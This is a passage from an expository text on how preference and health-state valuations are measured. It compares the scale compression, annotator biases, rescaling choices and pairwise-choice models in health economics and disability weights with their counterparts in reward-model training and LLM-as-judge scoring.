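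Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, the reward models kept most of what they had learned. Reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps removed nearly all of it. This does not show that hesitation over close pairs is equally harmful, because an annotator who cannot decide still picks the better response about half the time, whereas Wu's labels were wrong for every close pair. Annotators could make such a consistent error in practice if they settled close cases by a shared habit, such as choosing the longer response.

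Different kinds of preferences can also produce the same average. Suppose 60% of annotators choose A over B. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of 0.41 points in each of the following situations, but repeating the question would give very different results.

| Annotators' preferences | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A and chooses it 60% of the time | 52% |
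| 20% always choose A, and the rest answer at random | 60% |
| 60% always choose A, and 40% always choose B | 100% |

A small lead for response A is a fair summary if everyone slightly prefers A. If most people are guessing, the lead understates how strongly the few with an opinion prefer A. If the group has two firm camps, the lead hides a disagreement that no single score can represent. Developers can rarely tell which is the case because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, widely used preference datasets seldom include repeat judgments of the same response by the same person.

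## Why do answers bunch together on a response scale?

Numerical scores can show how much better one response is than another, which a simple choice between them can't. An annotator who finds one response slightly better can give the pair 6 and 5 out of 7, and one who finds it far better can give them 7 and 2. But the gap between two scores is informative only if people use enough of the scale and use it in roughly the same way. Health economists have found several reasons why respondents often do neither. The resulting problem is called scale compression: answers bunch on part of the scale, so large real differences look small.

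### The ends of the line

Many people avoid the two ends of a visual analogue scale, a habit known as end aversion. One likely reason is that a respondent who marks a state at 2 has almost no room left for a worse one. In *Head-to-head comparison of health-state values derived by a probabilistic choice model* (2016), Krabbe, Stolk and colleagues asked 1,775 people in four countries to choose between pairs of EQ-5D states and then mark both states on a line. The average marks for the 400 states all fell between about 40 and 70. End aversion could explain this, but so could averaging, which narrows the range, and the fact that most combinations of health problems are neither very mild nor very severe.

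A model fitted to the same people's choices gave values that were further apart for severe states than the values from their marks on the line, as end aversion at the bottom of the line would predict. The model's values were also closer together for mild states, which end aversion doesn't explain. Because the relationship between the two sets of values is curved, at least one method isn't producing cardinal values, but we can't tell which from the data.

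Marks also depend on which other states a respondent sees. People tend to spread whatever they are judging over the available line, so a state with moderate pain might land at 30 among milder states and at 70 among severe ones. Krabbe treats it as a basic requirement of measurement that a state's value not depend on the other states shown. *Reference bias* (McPhail, Beller and Haines, 2010) reports a randomised trial in which participants rated their own health higher on average after seeing extreme health states, though the effect varied from person to person.

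### Values pressed towards 1

Most people are reluctant to risk death, so the values they give mild and moderate conditions in a standard gamble bunch near the top of the scale, as in the thyroid cancer study.

Some researchers link gamble utilities to visual analogue ratings with a power curve:

1 − gamble utility = (1 − rating)^b.

If *b* = 2, for example, ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 become gamble utilities of 0.99 and 0.96, while ratings of 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.51 and 0.36. The same 0.1 difference in ratings therefore produces five times as large a difference in gamble utility between the severe states as between the mild ones. A treatment that moves patients from a rating of 0.8 to 0.9 for ten years gains 1 QALY by the ratings and 0.3 by the gamble utilities. According to *Do visual analogue scale (VAS) derived standard gamble (SG) utilities agree*, no single curve converts ratings into gamble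 utilities, because people's attitude to risk changes with the context.

### Refusals and round numbers

In a time trade-off, someone who refuses to give up any time gives the health state a utility of 1, the same as full health. Refusal is common for mild conditions. In *Willingness to pay for one quality-adjusted life year in Iran*, 72% of respondents would trade no time to avoid allergic rhinitis, compared with 3% for a spinal cord lesion. *Acute and chronic impact of cardiovascular events on health state utilities* found that 49% would trade no time to avoid the long-term effects of acute coronary syndrome, compared with 3% for an acute stroke.

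*Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* (Essink-Bot, Stuifbergen and colleagues, 2007) describes one explanation, that people have a threshold below which no health problem seems worth any loss of life. Coarse steps in the interview also make answers bunch together. Someone willing to give up two months out of ten years has a utility of about 0.98, but an interview that moves in half-year steps can record that answer only as 1 or 0.95.

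Other refusals come from misunderstanding. In a 2016 study in Trinidad and Tobago, 10% of respondents refused to trade for any health state. Only 0.2% did in the later study, and *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* partly attributes the drop to quality checks that made interviewers explain the task.

Answers can also bunch at the bottom of the scale. In *What utility scores do mental health service users*, an online survey of patients, professionals and the public, 49% of participants gave up all ten years to avoid psychosis. Their answers are identical even though they may not all have thought psychosis was equally bad.

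People also prefer round numbers. In *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017), 996 people in England each valued ten states by time trade-off. Their answers clustered at 1, 0.5 and 0, which correspond to ten, five and zero healthy years. In pilot studies in England and the Netherlands, reported in *One-to-one versus group setting for conducting computer-assisted TTO studies* (Shah, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013), answers piled up at whole years, with very few half a year to either side. The most common answer was that a state was exactly as bad as being dead, a value of zero. In England 37.5% of respondents said this of at least one of five states, and in the Netherlands 48.2% did. Some of them may have chosen zero because it was a convenient place to stop.

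Rounding alone does not explain all of the bunching. In *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, Shmueli (2005) examined more than 4,500 Israelis' ratings of their own health. Ratings ending in 0 were most common around 50 and became rarer towards 100. If people simply rounded a precise internal value to the nearest ten, they should do so equally often along the whole scale. They may make finer distinctions when they feel close to full health.

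### Choosing where the scale ends

For states worse than dead, the lowest possible value comes from the design of the task. In the UK study of 1993, respondents who considered a state worse than dead chose between dying immediately and living 10 − *x* years in that state followed by *x* years in full health. The interviewer varied *x* until the two options seemed equal. Since death is worth 0,

(10 − x) × u + x × 1 = 0, so u = −x/(10 − x).

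If four healthy years just compensate for six years in the state, its utility is −4/6, or −0.67. The interview moved in steps of three months, so the largest possible compensation was 9.75 healthy years for three months in the state, which gives a minimum utility of −9.75/0.25 = −39. Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2009) point out in *A uniform Time Trade Off method* that this minimum depends on an apparently harmless choice of units. Steps of a year would have made it −9, and steps of a month −119.

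A few answers near −39 can outweigh many ordinary ones, so the analysts rescaled every negative value. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, which used the same method, gives the formula as *v*/(1 − *v*), where *v* is the raw value. This turns −39 into −0.975 and −0.67 into −0.4. It replaces −*x*/(10 − *x*) with −*x*/10, so no value can fall below −1.

*The episodic random utility model unifies time trade-off and discrete choice approaches* (Craig and Busschbach, 2009) recalculated the average values of the 42 states in the UK study. It also proposed a method that needs no rescaling, which adds up the respondents' answers before dividing and gives little weight to an answer in which the bad state lasts only a few months.

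| Treatment of the same answers | States below 0 | Some problems in all five areas | Worst state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 31 of 42 | −0.003 | −8.883 |
| UK rescaling | 16 of 42 | 0.501 | −0.539 |
| Craig and Busschbach's method | 3 of 42 | 0.599 | −0.304 |

Having some problems in every area of health is about as bad as being dead according to the raw averages, but worth half of full health according to the rescaled ones. The national value set used the rescaled answers, giving negative values to 84 of the 243 possible states and putting the worst at −0.594.

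Craig and Busschbach's method, in the last row, is also contestable because it gives extreme answers little weight. Suppose one respondent values a state at 0.5 and another at −39. The raw average is −19.25 and the rescaled average is −0.24, but their method gives 0.48, almost as if the second person had not answered. This protects the average from careless extreme answers, but it also discounts people who really find the state unbearable.

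Researchers in the United States used the UK interview and the same 42 states, but divided negative values by 39. This turns an answer of −0.67 into −0.02, whereas the UK formula gives −0.4. *Choice of Transformation of Negative Utilities* (Augestad, Rand-Hendriksen and colleagues, 2009) measured the effect by averaging the difference in value between every pair of states. The average was 0.345 in the published UK value set and 0.246 in the American one. When the American rescaling was applied to the British answers, the average fell to 0.255. Most of the apparent difference between the two countries therefore came from the choice of formula, which could make the same treatment look about a third more beneficial in Britain.

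No theory requires the scale to end at −1. Devlin and Tsuchiya argue that values below −1 make sense. Someone who lives to 52 in full health and then spends a year in a state worth −2 has 50 QALYs, the same as someone who dies at 50 in full health. *Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, reports that researchers still had not agreed on a lower bound.

Newer interviews put healthy years before the bad state, as in the skin-disease study. The lowest possible score is then minus the number of healthy years divided by the number of years in the bad state. Ten healthy years before ten bad ones give a minimum of −1, and 15 before ten give −1.5. This removes the need for rescaling, but some respondents run out of years to give up. In the English study, 4% of answers were exactly −1, and nobody knows how much lower those respondents would have gone.

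Researchers found that even the averages of negative answers bunched together, hardly falling as health states became more severe. This suggested that people were not answering the question properly. *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation* (Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, 2022) offers an explanation that does not assume this. Suppose Anna values a severe state at −0.5 and Ben values it at 0.1, so the average negative answer is −0.5. For a worse state, Anna says −0.6 and Ben says −0.1. Both have lowered their values, but the average negative answer has risen to −0.35 because it now includes Ben's.

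### People who use different parts of the scale

Essink-Bot and colleagues studied whether age affects health values and found a much larger difference between individuals. Respondents from the Rotterdam area valued six health states on a visual analogue scale and with two versions of the time trade-off, one over ten years and one over their remaining life expectancy. Among the 187 people left after exclusions, age explained 0.2% of the variation in answers.

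| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Health state | 36.8% |
| Respondent's general tendency to give high or low values | 11.1% |
| Respondent's tendency to do so with a particular method | 17.3% |
| Respondent's view of a particular state | 8.9% |
| Method, age and other combinations | 3.2% |
| Unexplained | 23.2% |

In the strongest pattern, some people gave high values in both time trade-offs and others gave low ones. One group of 27 people valued every state 0.24 to 0.43 below average in the time trade-offs, while another 22 people valued every state 0.12 to 0.50 above average. Both groups were much closer to the average on the visual analogue scale, and across the whole sample the pattern was unrelated to the marks on that scale. The researchers found no link between the pattern and sex, education, children, religion or illness.

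If the first group had simply disliked poor health more, its marks on the line should have been much lower too. These respondents may have been readier to give up years of life, or they may have handled the task differently. The distinction matters because a QALY is partly meant to measure readiness to give up years, not a habit of stopping early in the interview. Devlin and Shah's team faced the same uncertainty in England. Their model divided respondents into three groups whose values fell at different rates as health worsened, and the team thought different views about death might be the cause.

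### How scores of model responses are distributed

Human scores of chatbot responses lean towards the top of the scale, but they don't always bunch there. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) summarises two public datasets in which people scored responses from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.81 and 3.49, with standard deviations of 1.10 and 1.41. If people had used all five scores equally often, the standard deviation would also have been 1.41, so the second dataset shows no sign of compression. A high average may just mean that the responses were good. Bunching is a problem when people see a difference that their scores don't reflect, as with many of the ties in Bansal and colleagues' study.

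Scores from AI judges of that period bunched together much more. Girrbach and colleagues asked 12 of these judges to score responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time. GPT-4 had already picked the better response to each prompt. On a scale from 1 to 10, some judges' scores averaged between 7 and 8 even for the responses GPT-4 had rejected. The table shows how often each of two judges ranked a pair of responses in the same order as GPT-4.

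| Judge and scale | Same order | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Doubling the number of scores broke many ties, but only Llama's extra distinctions were useful. InternLM's broken ties were split about evenly between the two possible orders, so its extra distinctions were no better than guesses. When scoring was repeated, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and one-point changes can easily reverse the order of two answers scored 7 and 8.

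Some of the bunching happens at the last step, when a judge must give a single whole number. Suppose a judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to 5 for one response, and 60% to 4 and 40% to 3 for another. The most probable score is 4 for both, so the difference between them is lost. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss as a main reason why scores and comparisons conflict. Weighting each score by its probability gives 4.4 and 3.6, which preserves the difference. Girrbach and colleagues found that such methods raised average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points.

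LLM judges differ in where their scores bunch. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a preference for the score 4, while *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites studies in which judges kept to the middle of the scale. The range of the scale also matters. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) found that scores for summaries were highly sensitive to shifts in the range, and that models from the same family had similar biases.

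Newer models use scales more accurately, at least on simpler tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate how toxic or positive sentences were. They also varied the prompt and the scale, and converted all scores to a range from 1 to 7. Averaged over all the sentences, the models' scores typically differed from human scores by 0.11 points.

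However, changing only the scale could shift a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points. The judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because 0 looks like the score for a neutral sentence rather than a moderately toxic one. Scales with finer steps, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, reduced the typical error on a single sentence from 0.55 to 0.44 points. The researchers generated sentences that ranged widely in tone and toxicity, which are easier to tell apart than two good answers to the same question.

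### Adjusting for each annotator's habits

Human annotators also differ in what they think deserves a given score, as the experts judging Chinese paintings did. A common remedy is to normalise the scores within each annotator:

normalised score = (score − annotator's average) / annotator's standard deviation.

Suppose one annotator scores three responses 5, 6 and 7, and another scores them 1, 4 and 7. Normalising each annotator's scores turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this is an improvement. It is if the first annotator merely dislikes giving low scores. But if the first annotator thinks all three responses are good and the second thinks one is terrible, normalising erases a real disagreement.

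In the Rotterdam data, subtracting each person's average for each method would remove the general and method-specific tendencies in the table, which together account for 28.4% of the variation. The health states account for 36.8%. All respondents valued the same six states, so these tendencies cannot come from some people having seen worse states. Annotators, however, usually see different responses. If one annotator happens to judge a weak model and another a strong one, subtracting each annotator's average makes the two models look equally good.

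The two steps in the formula carry different risks. Subtracting an annotator's average doesn't change the difference between two scores from that annotator, so it is harmless when a developer uses only those differences. It matters when the level of the score has a meaning, as in a harm rating that decides whether a model should refuse. A strict annotator may be right that most of the prompts are dangerous, and subtracting the average would remove that judgment from the scores.

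Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the gaps between scores. If an annotator sees little difference between four responses and scores them 4, 4, 4 and 5, the gap between the 5 and the other scores becomes 2.3, even if the 5 was a whim. Normalising therefore helps most when annotators judge similar, randomly assigned responses and the developer has separate evidence that they differ more in their scoring habits than in their opinions.

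### What pairwise choices remove and what they hide

When annotators choose between two responses, they have no scale ends to avoid or round numbers to favor, and it doesn't matter whether they tend to score generously or strictly. Pairwise choices can also reveal preferences that ratings miss, as they did for many of the equal scores in Wang and colleagues' data. Replacing ratings with choices removes most of the bunching described here when the goal is to decide which response is better.

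Asking people to choose between two health states only hides the problem if we want to know how much better one is. Someone who would not give up a single week of life to cure allergic rhinitis will still choose full health over it, and so will someone who would give up a year. The time trade-off records a difference between these two people that their choices don't, though it may distort the size of that difference.

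Pairwise data can also conceal that some people's preferences do not fit on the scale. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* describes respondents who refuse to rank any living state below being dead. In a choice model, a preference that never reverses implies an infinite gap between two options. Pooling these respondents with others produces a finite gap, but its size depends partly on how many of them are in the sample.

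The same can happen when some annotators would never choose a response that helps with a violent crime, however well written, while others weigh the harm against the quality of the writing. A reward model fitted to their combined choices gives the harm a finite penalty, which the response's other qualities could outweigh.

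## Can pairwise choices show how much better one option is?

Many choices together can show how large a difference is, even though a single choice can't, because people disagree more often when two options are close in value. If 55% of annotators prefer response A to response B and 95% prefer A to C, then B is probably closer to A than C is. The Bradley–Terry and probit models turn such percentages into distances, and training on reward scores relies on those distances.

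The Global Burden of Disease project has used the same method to estimate disability weights since its 2010 round. Researchers have repeated its surveys in several countries, so we can see which parts of the method give consistent results.

### What the percentages determine

Neither model sets a zero point, because only differences between scores affect the predicted choices. A health survey can pair any state with any other, so the scores can shift without changing the predictions only if the same constant is added to all of them. In preference data, each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

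The unit is also a convention. In the probit model, the probability that people choose A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((*v*(A) − *v*(B)) / *s*),

where *v* is an option's underlying value, *s* is the typical size of the random error in a comparison, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A gap of 2 with an error of 1 and a gap of 4 with an error of 2 both give 97.7%, so the choices can't tell these cases apart. Analysts simply set *s* to 1. If hurried annotators value responses exactly as careful ones do but make errors twice as large, all their gaps come out half as large.

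Random answers distort the ratios between gaps as well as their sizes, whereas shrinking every gap by the same factor preserves the ratios. Suppose annotators answer 20% of comparisons at random and otherwise choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. On average, half of the random answers match what the annotator would have chosen anyway, so the effect is the same as reversing 10% of the labels.

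The table shows the gap that a Bradley–Terry model would estimate from unlimited data of this kind. Like reward scores, the gaps are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the better response wins.

| True gap | Wins without random answers | Wins with 20% random answers | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 1.83 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 2.18 |

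Random answers shrink a gap of 3 by 39% but a gap of 1 by only 22%, so the larger gap looks 2.4 times the size of the smaller one when it is actually three times the size. No estimated gap can exceed 2.20, however good the better response is, because random answers alone give the worse response 10% of the wins.

These errors affect training even when the order is right, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the result depend on the size of each lead. If the starting model produces two responses equally often and the penalty's weight β is 1, the model that maximises reward minus penalty produces the better response 95% of the time when its lead is 3, but only 86% of the time when its lead is 1.83. A developer could lower β to give the reward more influence, but that would scale all the leads equally, so their ratios would still be wrong.

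Even when annotators are attentive, the percentages depend on how easily they can see which response is better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous health advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected response in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

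### Disability weights from 379,492 choices

The Global Burden of Disease project multiplies the number of people living with a condition by its disability weight, then adds the years lost to early death. A weight of 0.2 therefore has to mean twice as much health loss as a weight of 0.1.

*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) surveyed the public instead of the medical experts used in 1996, and replaced person trade-offs with a much easier question. It surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 volunteers answered online. In the household surveys, each respondent was given 15 pairs of imaginary people, each with a briefly described health problem, and said which person in each pair was healthier. The researchers fitted a probit model to the resulting 379,492 choices about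 220 health states.

Putting the scores on a scale from full health to death required a different question. One of the four versions of the online survey asked people to compare two health programmes, one that saved lives and one that prevented a non-fatal illness. In this modified person trade-off, if people are evenly split between preventing 1,000 deaths and preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong illness, the illness has a disability weight of 1,000/5,000 = 0.2.

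The programme questions covered only 30 states. The researchers extended the results to the other states by assuming a straight-line relationship between the probit scores and a transformed weight:

ln(w / (1 − w)) = a + b × score.

The constants *a* and *b* supply the missing zero and unit, but the transformation on the left also determines how scores translate into weights. If *b* is 1, a one-point step in score can raise a weight from 0.27 to 0.50 for fairly severe states but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for very mild ones, even though the two steps are equal on the scale derived from the pairwise choices. Salomon and colleagues chose this transformation because it had fitted earlier data on disability weights well.

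The weights for mild conditions depend most on that assumption. Later surveys that copied the questionnaire asked people to choose between preventing 1,000 deaths and preventing up to 10,000 cases of a condition. The largest number of cases corresponds to a weight of 0.1, so people who think a condition deserves 0.05 and people who think it deserves 0.005 would both always choose to prevent the deaths. In the 2010 results, 101 of the 220 weights were below 0.1.

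Many of these were much lower than before, while the weights of some painful or disabling conditions rose:

| Condition | Earlier weight | 2010 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Amputated fingers | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 |

With the earlier weight, 100,000 people living with infertility for a year lose the equivalent of 18,000 healthy years, compared with 1,000 with the new one. Changing the question probably explains part of this drop. Infertility can cause great unhappiness, but people may reasonably call an infertile person healthy. Salomon and colleagues intended to measure loss of health, not of wellbeing in general, and suggest that this focus may also have lowered the weight for blindness.

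### How much agreement was there?

The scores from each survey correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The online volunteers were the most educated group and the Tanzanians the least, yet their scores correlated at 0.89. The researchers concluded that people in very different societies share many values about health.

The correlations support a narrower conclusion, because they would still be perfect if every gap between states were twice as large in one country as in another. The household surveys also left out the programme questions, so they can't show whether people in different countries make the same trade-offs between illness and death, as Salomon and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the short descriptions may have exaggerated agreement by leaving out things on which people differ.

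Nord (2013), in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, argued that the project had clearly overstated international agreement. He also objected that "health" has no clear meaning as a single quantity. In everyday language, people with an infection are ill, but the dead are not, and people who have lost a leg may not be. Asking who is healthier could therefore underrate physical disability. Finally, he complained that nobody had validated the conversion of pairwise choices into weights with meaningful ratios. Asking more people the same question can't answer that complaint, because it concerns how the analysts do the conversion.

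Other critics questioned the descriptions themselves. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) revised 30 of them and collected new choices for *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*. The main change to the description of complete hearing loss was the addition of social isolation, and the weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. For a treated spinal cord injury below the neck, the new description mentioned incontinence, and the weight rose from 0.047 to 0.296. Both increases were more than sixfold, far larger than most framing effects in valuation studies.

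By contrast, scores were almost the same whether respondents imagined the conditions lasting a week or a lifetime (correlation 0.98). This supports the project's practice of multiplying a single weight by the time lived with a condition, but it may just mean that people don't think about duration when asked who is healthier.

### Good choices, poor anchors

The new choices for the 2013 round came from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, report that the four countries' scores correlated closely (0.86 to 0.94). Some respondents saw their first pair again as the fifteenth question. They chose the same person 75% of the time if the order was unchanged and 73% if it was reversed. These rates are no better than the retest figures for pairwise choices between EQ-5D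 states, even though the repeat came within the same survey. Averaging over thousands of people still gave an orderly set of scores.

The programme questions went much worse. If an illness has a weight of 0.3, preventing 1,500 cases is worth as much as preventing 450 deaths, and preventing 10,000 cases is worth as much as preventing 3,000 deaths. Anyone who accepts that weight should prefer preventing 1,000 deaths to preventing 1,500 cases, but should switch when the number of cases is 10,000. Yet when the number of cases rose from 1,500 to 10,000, the share of people who chose to prevent the illness increased by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. The severity of the illness also made surprisingly little difference.

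Many people may have answered at random, which would pull every percentage towards 50%. Haagsma and colleagues noted that the online volunteers in the 2010 study had sought out the survey, and that 93% of them had higher education, compared with 25% of their own sample. They concluded that these questions may not suit online surveys of the general public, and fitted a curve that converted their scores into the 2010 weights. The European weights therefore contain no new evidence about how Europeans compare illness with death.

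Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) found the same thing in Japan. In their survey of 37,318 people, *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, about half chose each programme, regardless of how severe the illness was. The researchers used the 2010 programme answers to set the scale. Haagsma and Charalampous left the programme questions out of their Dutch survey and anchored the scores on the 2013 weights.

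| Survey | Same choice when a pair was repeated | Source of the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Four European countries, 2013 | 75% (same order), 73% (reversed) | 2010 weights |
| Japan, 2019 | 78% | 2010 programme answers |
| Netherlands, 2023 | 74% (same order), 73% (reversed) | 2013 weights |

The 2013 weights also depend on the 2010 programme answers, so all these scales depend on one group of well-educated volunteers who answered an online survey in 2010 and 2011. The project's 2021 round does too, judging by the description of its weights in *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*.

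Even with a shared anchor, two sets of weights can be highly correlated and still differ greatly. The Japanese weights had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the 2013 weights, but 55 of the 226 comparable weights (24%) differed by more than a factor of two. Losing a toe had a weight of 0.080 in Japan and 0.006 in the 2013 set. Injuries generally had higher weights in Japan, and mental disorders lower ones. Some of the differences are probably errors, since a moderate infection had a higher Japanese weight (0.424) than a severe one (0.242). In the Dutch study, the correlation with the European weights was 0.94, yet 54% of the Dutch weights were outside the European margins of error.

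A developer who reports that two reward models' scores are highly correlated could miss the same kind of difference. The models might rank most responses the same way even though one penalizes a minor error ten times as heavily as the other.

### Putting "dead" among the options

The anchoring question may be unnecessary if "dead" and "full health" are options in the pairwise choices. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) added both to a list of 256 health states. Each of 5,916 people made 15 comparisons, and the researchers rescaled the results so that full health had a weight of 0 and being dead had a weight of 1.

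The order of the states was plausible, and the correlation with the 2010 weights was 0.80. But mild states had far higher weights than in the 2010 study. A mild infection had a weight of 0.111 instead of 0.005, and mildly impaired distance vision had 0.084 instead of 0.004. Fewer than a third of the weights were below 0.4, compared with 85% in 2010. Even the EQ-5D state with no problems in any area had a weight of 0.116.

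Random answers could produce this pattern, because they shrink large gaps most. Suppose a mild illness is 1 log-odds unit from full health and being dead is 6 units away, so the illness should have a weight of 1/6, or about 0.17. If 20% of answers are random and people compare each state directly with full health, the measured gaps shrink to 0.78 and 2.18, and the weight rises to 0.36. The Korean analysis also used indirect comparisons and rescaled probabilities instead of log-odds, so this calculation can't show how much of the difference comes from random answers.

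A more basic difficulty is that choices don't show how much better an option is when almost everyone prefers it. Almost everyone will say, for example, that a living person with a cold is healthier than a dead one. Comparisons with "dead" are therefore informative only for very severe states, where people sometimes disagree.

The Korean researchers preferred this design partly because the alternatives looked worse. When they used programme questions as the anchor, all the weights for the 220 states from the 2010 study fell between 0.2 and 0.5, so the scale barely distinguished minor complaints from severe ones.

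Asking each person for an anchor doesn't guarantee a stable one either. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* reports results for a newer online method that participants completed twice. When they chose between being dead and the worst health state on a questionnaire, 83% made the same choice both times. But the numbers used to anchor each person's scale had a retest agreement of only 0.12 out of 1.

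### Trade-offs between prompts

Reward modelling has no equivalent of the programme questions. Annotators compare responses to one prompt at a time, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that rankings within each prompt are not enough to choose the best model. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. Model A gives a better answer to a medical question, and model B writes a better birthday message. Two developers agree about which response is better in each case, but the first cares more about the medical question and the second cares more about the message. Their preference data are identical, so an algorithm that receives only these data must give them the same model, although model A is better for the first developer and model B is better for the second.

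The proof assumes that annotators make no errors and always agree. Real annotators disagree, and the Bradley–Terry model uses that disagreement to estimate the size of each difference. Whitfill and Slocum reply that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair, so they don't show how often annotators disagree about it. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from many similar pairs, but it would still learn how reliably people notice a kind of improvement, which is a poor guide to how much the improvement matters.

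This matters because training cannot find the best response to every prompt separately. A single network produces all the responses, and the drift penalty limits how far it can change. In one training run, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 pairs that the model did not train on. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those pairs may have had unusual or mistaken labels, but the rest suggest that training improves some prompts at the expense of others, without any data on which ones matter more.

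Even if a reward model captures how much better one response is than another, some training algorithms discard part of that information. Group relative policy optimisation, in its original form, divides the differences between responses' scores by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. A prompt whose responses barely differ can therefore influence training as much as one with some dangerous responses.

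### Asking what an improvement is worth

In August 2025, Whitfill and Slocum proposed asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Unlike a reward score, a dollar means the same thing whether the response is a poem or an answer about taxes. Five annotators judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses. Giving an amount took them about 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better response. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, so that someone who always named large sums would not dominate.

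A model can then learn from the amounts directly. If an annotator would pay *w* to move from response *y* to response *y′*, training minimises

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)².

If one response is worth $1 more than its rival and another is worth $5 more than its rival, the second response's lead in reward should be five times the first's, even if every annotator would prefer both responses to their rivals.

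The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to judge which model was better overall. Across 401 cases, training on amounts favoured the annotator's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about trade-offs, but the test was easy because the same person supplied the amounts and judged the models on the same three prompts.

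A larger experiment trained Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, on the full dataset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI judge, labeled each pair as differing in substance or only in style.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the annotators' preference | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
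| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts did about as well overall as the other model. As expected, it did better on pairs the annotators thought important and worse on style. But the gains were small, and neither model did much better than chance at matching the annotators' preferences.

In a simulation, training on exact differences in score gave a 50% higher average reward than training on which response won. Those differences came from another reward model and contained no human error, so the result shows how much perfect answers would help. Nobody paid real money in the human study, and people often name different sums when they have to pay. The researchers also didn't check the amounts by asking the same person twice. Analysts came to doubt the programme questions in Europe and Japan, which had also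 looked like a reasonable way to set a unit, after checking whether the answers changed with the number of people helped.

### Graded preference labels

Many annotators already say whether a response is slightly better, better or much better. Suppose a developer codes these labels as *m* = 1, 2 and 3. One way to use them is to multiply the loss for each pair by *m*:

loss = −m × log σ(r(w) − r(l)).

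A strong preference then counts as three slight ones. If 90% of annotators choose A and 10% choose B, the ordinary formula gives A a lead of 2.2 points. With this weighting, the lead rises to 3.3 if those who choose A find it much better and the others find B only slightly better. If everyone reports a strong preference, the lead stays at 2.2 because both sides' counts are tripled.

Another way is to require a larger lead when the preference is stronger:

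loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l) − m).

With *m* = 1, a response that leads by 1 point has a loss of 0.69, the same as a tie under the ordinary formula, so training keeps widening the gap.

Wang and colleagues' reward models scored slightly higher when training gave more weight to stronger preferences, so annotators' grades of preference strength contain useful information. But coding the grades as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that "much better" is worth three times "slightly better", which annotators never said. Whitfill and Slocum similarly object that 5 out of 5 on a rating scale is not meaningfully five times as good as 1 out of 5.

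The labels may also mean different things for different prompts. An annotator might call a limerick much better because it rhymes and a medical answer much better because it gives a safe dose. Annotators might also choose "much better" because they are certain which response is better, even when the difference is minor, such as an obvious typo in one of two nearly identical responses. Instructions could reduce both problems, for example by defining each label by its consequences for the user.

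### Adding rewards together

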